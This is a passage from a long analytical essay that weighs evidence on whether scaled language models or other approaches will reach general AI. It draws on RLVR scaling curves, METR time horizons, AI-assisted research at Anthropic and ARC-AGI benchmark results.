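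Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. The fitted values were A = 0.645, Cₘ = 10,909 and B = 1.70. The table is based on an assumed starting value of 35%.

| GPU-hours | Share of the eventual gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 41.2% |
| 10,909 | 50% | 49.8% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 62.4% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 63.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 64.5% |

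The second 50,000 hours raised the pass rate by 1.4 percentage points, and another 900,000 would raise it by 0.7. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it predicted the second half well. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted an eventual pass rate of 100% when fitted to the first half.

The ceiling applies only to one model, one set of problems and one method, all of which can change. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling of an early version of the method from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645 but slowed early progress. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a ceiling of 0.710 and overtook the small one using a sixth as much RLVR computation. The error margin on each ceiling is about 0.02, so these differences are real.

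A single training run that levels off is therefore almost no evidence against N. It would be much stronger evidence if the ceiling stopped rising as companies enlarged their models and improved their methods, but frontier laboratories don't publish the series of fitted curves needed to show this.

The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked whether such curves work for other kinds of task. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of training, one with a ceiling and one that rises by the same amount with every doubling of computing power, and then continued training to step 350. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, so steady gains so far don't show how near the ceiling is. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer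 to the curve without a ceiling, while the performance of one trained on mathematics and code began to flatten. Predictions held up for mathematics scores but were much less reliable for coding and planning.

### Whether RLVR adds abilities

One explanation for the ceiling is that RLVR can only draw out abilities that a model gained in pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of solving it within *k* attempts.

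A model can improve at *k* = 1 and get worse at large *k*. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model (the model before RLVR) solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. RLVR raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 16%. With 128 attempts, the base model reaches 96% and the trained model 50%.

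Yue and colleagues found this crossing repeatedly. On mathematics, they compared Qwen and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR, and they made similar comparisons on programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, success at the first attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell.

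A model given enough attempts may get the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the working for the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had solved 25 problems with a success rate under 5%, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had. By contrast, distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one's written solutions, raised the number of problems the small model could solve at every *k*.

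The best-known reply is that such training runs were too short. In the ProRL experiment, as Khatri and colleagues describe it, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and reported solutions that the base model could not produce. Wen and colleagues separately argue that grading the reasoning as well as the final answer changes the comparison.

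Cheng and colleagues found that both sides can be right. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. They usually saw the pattern that Yue and colleagues had reported, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base Qwen model rarely solved, RLVR raised success at the first attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming test.

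They also sorted the Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions by strategy, with 16 attempts per question. After RLVR, the model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24, yet 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 attempts. RLVR may not have invented these strategies, because one that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RLVR can widen the range of solved problems just by making rare strategies common.

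The dispute matters less for choosing between N and D than its prominence suggests. In Byrnes's example of a 20-step problem, RLVR made a practically hopeless task solvable, and no feasible number of attempts would have revealed the ability in the base model. A company that wants the problem solved has no reason to care whether the ability is new. If the base model does set a limit, a supporter of N can propose a better one.

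The limit matters more where no automatic check exists. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts is useful only to someone who can identify the correct attempt, and RLVR needs the same check to make correct attempts more likely. Cheng and colleagues found no dependable way to avoid needing this check, as training on the same mathematics problems moved the Qwen and Gemma models' scores in opposite directions on many tests in other subjects.

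### What another jump would cost

Ord's main concern is price. If RLVR needs twice as many tenfold increases in computation as answering does for the same gain, then RLVR computation must grow by the square of the factor for computation per answer. He also uses estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute, and by Jones that a thousandfold increase in computation per answer is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a hundredfold increase in pretraining.

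| Increase in computation per answer | Increase in RLVR with the same effect |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1,000 times (about one GPT generation) | 1,000,000 times |

Early increases in RLVR added little to total training compute because companies started from so little. If RLVR goes from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, the total rises by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase in RLVR takes the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. xAI suggested in July 2025 that it had reached this point with its Grok 4 model. Ord calculates that a millionfold increase from there would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size and running them on five years of the world's electricity production.

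He concluded in October 2025 that another tenfold increase might bring one more jump beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling of RLVR ended, and that later gains would have to come mainly from longer and more expensive answers. If he is right, the version of N that is limited to computing power people could assemble loses one of its main supports.

The evidence for the estimate is weak, as Ord partly acknowledges. It comes mostly from OpenAI's charts for a few models, including some charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and from the straight middle part of a curve that must bend. The estimate also assumes that the method stays the same. Khatri and colleagues got large differences from changes in method that required almost no extra resources, and using a larger base model reduced the RLVR computation they needed by five-sixths. If researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from the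 same computing power, a low return at present matters less.

### The record on checkable tasks

Progress did not visibly slow in the year after Ord wrote. METR's time horizon is the human working time needed for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

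The last figure is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. A test can locate a model's limit only if it includes enough tasks both below and above that limit. By May 2026 METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The choice of success rate matters almost as much. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An employer who can't easily tell good work from bad will care more about the 80% figure.

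Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising the horizon tenfold from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it tenfold again to 5 hours. This makes the growth from GPT-4, at 4 minutes, to o1 look less impressive, and the growth since o1 look more impressive.

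In November METR published a new assessment with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

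Two other measures also show no stall on checkable tasks. By Epoch's figures, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about the same pace as over the previous year. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score at about 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch corrected errors and reduced the set from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections alone can't explain so large a rise. The test is now too easy to detect further improvement.

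Closed laboratories keep their designs secret, so some of these gains may have come from outside the recipe. If they came from within it, language models had not already reached their limit on problems with checkable answers, though a version of D in which the limit lies in other kinds of work could still be true.

### Models that do AI research

AI research is a useful place to look for that limit because it combines programming, which offers many ways to check the work, with choosing what to try next, which offers few. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses ratings by the company's own models to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, under human supervision. Anthropic reported in September that the share had risen from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

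A model can lead many tasks without making the company much faster, because people may still have to choose the tasks, wait for experiments and check the results. In September Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its research speed. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. Since October 2025, the company's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according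 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the causes add, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and would on its own have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the report shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The figures don't show whether research speed has doubled, since the interval includes values well below 2. METR widens the range to between 1.3 and 3 to allow for other sources of error. Infobae adds that the index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast by comparison. However, METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

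Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, replied that publishing it would risk showing other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff said they were about 12 times as productive with its best unreleased model. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual productivity isn't the same as the company's overall speed.

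The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano can explain much of the acceleration by increased spending and other inputs. His main evidence is the success rates that OpenAI and Google have published for jobs their own researchers give to AI. The models could complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Among the models METR tested, every five points on Epoch's index corresponded to a doubling of the task length they could handle at that success rate. By that rule, the models should have been able to handle tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI, or nearly 9 hours, and 41 times as long at Google.

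Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. Part of the remaining gap arises because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular field might work up to ten times as fast. At OpenAI, a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of about a factor of three. Researchers may also give models harder jobs as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. But Naam reports that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts, and experts' greater speed can't explain that slower growth.

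METR has also compared models and people by cost. It used a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR roughly estimates that human contributors spend $2,500 for each further 1% of speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvements, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The best of the six models tested was more cost-effective than a person up to a budget of about $3,300, beyond which people were more cost-effective. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

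All of this is consistent with models having become very good assistants to people who supply the direction, which both N and D allow. Faster research would bring AGI closer under either thesis, and under D it might do so by helping people find the method that replaces language models.

### Patel's argument about training in advance

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel notes that AI laboratories pay a whole industry of suppliers for training environments in which models practise tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, as people do. If they won't, he thinks AGI is not imminent, because people don't need to rehearse every program they might one day have to use.

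Patel considers two replies. The first is that the practice helps build an automated AI researcher, which will then solve the problem of learning. He answers that such a researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so laboratories that teach models to make them must expect models to keep generalising badly. The second is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools, but thinks it overlooks how much of a job is specific to one workplace.

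Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem for deep learning. Patel argues, as he does about his editors, that nobody would build a separate training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task.

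The argument about purchases is weaker than the argument about macrophages. Suppose a set of spreadsheet exercises costs $5 million and brings in an extra $2 million a month. The set pays for itself in under three months, so a company should buy it even if it expects models to learn on the job within a year. Selling a model that makes slides also helps pay for the computers an automated researcher would need. Laboratories would buy these exercises whether N or D is true, so the purchases are little evidence for either.

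Patel also wrote that RLVR had no well-fitted public trend. Khatri and colleagues had published one two months earlier, but it gives little support to the optimists he was criticising, because it has a ceiling and applies to problems like those in training.

The record since then supports part of Patel's case. Models trained in advance have apparently made AI research at Anthropic considerably faster, without any breakthrough in learning on the job. This counts against his suggestion that scaling up RLVR would do little to automate research soon. However, people still direct the work, and the models failed at METR's task of designing tests, which takes the kind of judgement he has in mind. Patel remarked that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but useful only as fast as the pessimists predicted. Naam's figures from OpenAI are close to what he described.

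### Three outcomes

"Reasoning models keep improving" covers outcomes that deserve very different weights as evidence. The table starts with probabilities of 40% for N, 40% for D and 20% for O, and shows how each outcome alone would change them. The likelihoods are illustrative, and the first and last rows repeat earlier examples for comparison.

| Outcome | Likelihood under N, D, O | N after | D after | O after |
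|---|---|---|---|---|
| A record on a hard test with automatic checks | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 47% | 42% | 11% |
| Similar gains on tasks without automatic checks | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 67% | 29% | 5% |
| A year's stall in language models generally | 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 | 17% | 50% | 33% |

RLVR is designed to raise scores on tasks that can be checked automatically. A developer with a checker can generate millions of attempts and reinforce the ones that pass, so someone who holds D should expect models to keep setting records in mathematics and programming for some time. Language models could do so even in a year when they stopped improving at most other work.

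Gains on tasks that can't be checked automatically are better evidence for the narrow thesis, because the thesis depends on them. Most work is of this kind. It may take years to learn whether a company should have entered a market or a scientist should have abandoned a project, and nobody can repeat the decision a million times. If practice on mathematics also makes models better at such decisions, scaling can improve them at work they weren't trained for. If it doesn't, each kind of work needs its own training, which may be unaffordable for many of them.

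METR's November results show that models are still poor at some tasks of this kind, but N predicts improvement from one generation to the next, which a single assessment can't measure. It would also help to know how many test designs by human researchers METR's staff would have called useful.

A stall would raise D, but it would raise O by a larger proportion. Scaling might fail because language models learn from text, a problem that another kind of deep learning could fix. But it might also fail because networks trained by gradient descent need too many examples and cope badly with situations unlike their training, in which case other deep-learning systems would probably have the same problems. We couldn't tell which of these had caused the stall unless a different kind of deep-learning system was advancing at the same time.

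METR's task could become a fair test of whether gains carry over. Each year, METR could mix designs by the newest models with designs by its own researchers, and have staff judge which are useful without knowing who produced them. The models would pass if, by the end of 2028, the share of their designs judged useful was at least as high as the researchers' share. The developers would have to certify that they had not trained the models on test design with experts marking the results. If models passed only after such training, they would still be useful to METR, but the developers would have to hire a new set of experts to train them for the next job.

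## Learning new tasks from little experience

People can often learn a task from a few examples, unlike a model that needs a new set of experts to train it for each job. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, Sutskever told Patel that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he considers their most fundamental defect. If he is right and scale doesn't fix it, that would be strong evidence against the narrow thesis.

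His claim can refer to learning during training or learning afterwards. Sample efficiency in training is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given skill level from scratch. Learning within a task is what the trained system learns from a few examples or moves, usually without changing its weights. A system can be very bad at the first and good at the second. A person who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 146 million words in 20 years. Even the fairly small models in Moonshot's comparison of attention designs were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly 10,000 times as much. But a model trained on that much text may still work out an unfamiliar game in 50 moves.

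For the narrow thesis (N) to be true, an AI system must be able to learn quickly within a task, because AGI has to cope with work nobody prepared it for. The system doesn't have to be sample-efficient in training, as long as people can supply enough data. N could therefore be true even if Sutskever is right about training.

### Sutskever's claim

Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first student, because companies train them on every programming problem they can find and then generate more. Like Tworek, he suspects that the training tasks resemble the tests too closely. That would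 explain how a model can score well on hard tests but introduce a second bug when a user asks it to fix the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

Part of Sutskever's explanation is that people have a good value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that she has made a mistake, and a learner driver can tell that he is driving badly without an instructor's score. But Sutskever says reinforcement learning could achieve the same things without a value function, only more slowly, so this can't be the whole difference. He believes people's abilities prove that some better principle of learning exists. He declined to describe his opinions about what it is, so outsiders can't tell whether it would be another kind of deep learning (D) or a fundamentally new idea (O).

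### Ten hours and 200 million miles

Driving is the usual example. Sutskever credits LeCun with observing that a teenager learns to drive in about 10 hours. At 30 miles an hour, that is 300 miles. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, or about 670,000 times as far.

The ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in learning. Waymo's cars drove most of those miles after they could carry passengers without a driver, so the figure mostly reflects use rather than learning. The teenager is also still learning after 10 hours. Many American states require 40 or 50 hours of supervised practice, and new drivers still crash much more often than experienced ones. The teenager also has years of earlier experience to draw on, as does someone learning to operate a robot by remote control.

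Even a corrected ratio would probably be large, but it would do little to distinguish N from D. Waymo's system uses deep learning and isn't simply a scaled-up language model. If it needs far more driving than a person does, the cause may be a limitation of deep learning generally, which would make O more likely and both N and D less likely.

### Evolution as pretraining

Defenders of language models reply that this comparison leaves out human evolution. A network starts from random weights, whereas a baby's brain is the product of billions of years of evolution. On this view, pretraining has to supply what humans get from both evolution and childhood, so it takes more data than one lifetime provides.

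Sutskever accepts part of this. He thinks evolution may have given people a lot of help with vision, hearing and movement, which their ancestors needed for millions of years. He remembers that at five he could recognise cars well enough for driving, although a small child sees little variety. But evolution had no time to prepare anyone for algebra or programming, and people learn those well too. He concludes that people "might just have better machine learning, period".

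One weakness in his argument is that people invented mathematics and programming languages, and kept the notations that humans could learn. Algebra may also draw on much older abilities with space, quantity and language. A model has to learn subjects that people designed for human learners.

The evolutionary reply also has a weakness, because evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of at most 2 bits each, or about 750 megabytes. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, about 3,700 times as much. The genome therefore can't hold nearly as much detailed knowledge as a large model, but it could hold a very good learning procedure and some useful drives. The researchers who design a network and its training method do much of what evolution did for the brain, and pretraining is closer to childhood than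 the reply assumes. A better learning procedure could therefore exist, as D predicts, but this doesn't show that language models need one.

### What the ARC tests ask

The ARC-AGI tests measure learning within a task. François Chollet introduced the first in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs them. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows a pattern before and after a change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of its smallest neighbour. The solver has two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved.

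ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test includes only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts (ARC Prize, 2025). Models of the time scored much lower on it than on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting but 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). The Foundation treats scores below 5% as mostly noise.

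Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen a lot since, but part of the rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent millions of them and train it on the correct solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* reports one sign that models had seen a lot of ARC material. The Foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers, and in its reasoning the model used the correct ARC colour for each number, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours.

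ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the keys do and how to win by experimenting. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge doesn't help much.

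The score depends on the number of moves. For each level the agent completes, it is:

S = (*h*/*a*)²

Here *a* is the agent's number of moves and *h* is roughly the median for the people who completed the level. An agent that takes twice as many moves as the median person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that matched the human number on level 1, took twice as many moves on levels 2 and 3, and then got stuck would score:

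(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%

An agent can earn a small bonus for beating the human number on a level, but its score for the game can't exceed the combined weight of the levels it completed, which is 40% in this example. The final score is the average over all games.

The often-repeated statement that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

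### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

The Foundation keeps 55 games semi-private for testing commercial models. Its Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, gives every model the same short prompt and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The July score for Claude Opus 5 comes from the Foundation's post on that model.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score on the Standard harness |
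|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Most of this rise in scores probably reflects games that models had previously not understood at all. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, models usually fail because they don't work out how a game functions. Once a frontier model has done so, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The squared formula also makes some of the progress look larger than it was. An agent that finished every level with twice the human number of moves would score 25%, and cutting that to 1.26 times would raise the score to 63%.

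Astra also scored 99.9% on the same 55 games with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts the record when it grows too long, instead of dropping the oldest part. At its maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 98.6% and used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, averaging 51.7% fewer per level.

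### The model and the software around it

OpenAI had argued in July that the official harness made its models lose earlier context. The harness discarded the private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to interpret the game again each turn from a list of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI changed both settings and reran the model on the public games.

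| | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved and record compacted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The new software added 25 points to Sol's score and 37 to Astra's. Replacing Sol with Astra added 49 points without the software and 62 with it, even though the semi-private games are harder than the public ones. The new model therefore contributed more than the new software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which credits the model with both improvements.

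The software around a model can still matter more than its reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

To choose between N and D, we mainly need to know whether a harness contains human knowledge of the games. General memory software is part of the language-model recipe, so the 99.9% counts as a language-model result. A harness designed around particular games is different. Researchers at Duke University designed one around three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

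Nvidia researchers raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by putting it inside a supervising program that manages its memory, according to SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), a digest of AI-written news summaries. The 100% is hard to interpret because it would mean little if it came from the public games, where a program released by the Foundation also gets 100% by replaying human moves.

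The Standard scores are better evidence. The Foundation had said it expected AI systems to keep needing many more moves than people even when they could finish the games, and Astra's scores refuted this within six months of the launch. If such a result had a probability of 0.6 under N and 0.3 under D, it would favour N by 2 to 1. Practice on imitation games could weaken this evidence. The semi-private games are deliberately different from the public ones, but only the developers know how many similar games their models trained on. If heavy practice would have raised the probability under D to 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.2.

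The test also leaves out the cost of running the model. Astra's best run on the Provider Adapter cost about $340 per game, whereas the Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses, and most people who finished a game took under ten minutes. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so a high score doesn't show that a model could learn a profession or build up difficult concepts over several months. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

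### Very small networks

Some of the most surprising results on the earlier ARC tests came from networks that had never been trained on text. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 examples, according to *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). Before answering, it repeatedly passes information between a slow part meant for abstract planning and a fast part meant for detailed computation. Its developers reported a score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, but the Foundation measured 32% on its own hidden puzzles.

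The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, which is 400,000 times fewer than Kimi K3. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports. One small network *f* does all the work. It starts with the puzzle *x*, a rough answer *y* and some working memory *z*, and repeats two steps:

*z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), several times

*y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*), once

The network can correct its answer in each cycle. It has only two layers, but repeating them makes the whole computation much deeper, which avoids Anil's objection to a fixed number of layers. Both models fall outside the language-model recipe because they use a loop and are trained on whole answers, though people still made the puzzles.

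CompressARC is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It trains on a single puzzle at a time and looks for the shortest description that accounts for the examples. Of the systems discussed here, it comes closest to learning from the task alone. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports its score as 20–34%, depending on the set of puzzles.

Later work attributed the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's success mostly to its repeated correction of the answer. In 2025 the Foundation found that this repetition mattered much more than the division into slow and fast parts, and that an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well in the same setup. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Its own model keeps the repetition, and its developers report scores of about 54% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16% on ARC-AGI-2.

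The other major source of the gains was the training data. Both recursive models train on the worked examples of the puzzles that will appear in the test, but not on the test answers. The developers also turn, reflect and recolour each puzzle to make up to a thousand versions, so 1,000 examples become closer to a million. This adds the developers' knowledge of which changes leave a rule intact to the data. The network then learns a separate identifying vector for each puzzle. To produce an answer, it receives one grid and this vector, so only the vector identifies which rule to use. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) calls this arrangement identity conditioning. Someone has to train such a network on a new puzzle's examples before it can attempt the puzzle.

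These results show that a good design can replace a lot of data on one kind of puzzle. They are weak evidence about broad skills, because a network that solves grid puzzles can't book a flight or read the instructions for another test. The Tiny Recursive Model also got worse when its designer added layers, because the larger network memorised its few training puzzles. The model might behave differently with more varied data, but it would then be a less interesting example of learning from little data.

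Tufa Labs, a small research company, has competed with both kinds of system. It won the 2025 preview contest for ARC-AGI-3, scoring 12.58%, with a small image-processing network that learned which moves would change the screen. According to ARC Prize, by June 2026 it was leading the main competition with The Duck, a small open language model that writes and runs Python code. This change of method is weak evidence in favour of language models, since it comes from one company and the contests used different games.

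### A fair race

A comparison that could separate N from D would train two learners from random weights with the same amount of data and computing power. One would follow the language-model recipe, and the other would fall clearly outside it. After training, an independent group would write 200 new tasks for both learners, so that neither team could practise for them. The tasks might cover planning, mathematics, software, science and the use of unfamiliar tools, and each would allow only a few examples or a limited number of moves.

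The result to report is how many times as much training data the language model needs to equal the other learner's average score. As with the compute multipliers of new architectures, a constant factor matters much less than one that grows with scale. If the factor is three when the other learner trains on a billion tokens, and doubles with each tenfold increase, it reaches 48 at 10 trillion tokens. The language model would then need 480 trillion, which may well be more good text than people have ever written. A factor that grows like this might have a probability of 0.05 under N and 0.3 under D, which would favour D by 6 to 1, while a constant factor would barely change the odds.

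The comparison would need to cover at least three tenfold increases in scale, because an advantage over small language models may disappear against larger ones. Both teams should have the same tuning budget, since engineers have spent nine years improving the transformer and a new design would otherwise start at a disadvantage. If one learner practises in a simulator, its simulated experience has to count as data too.
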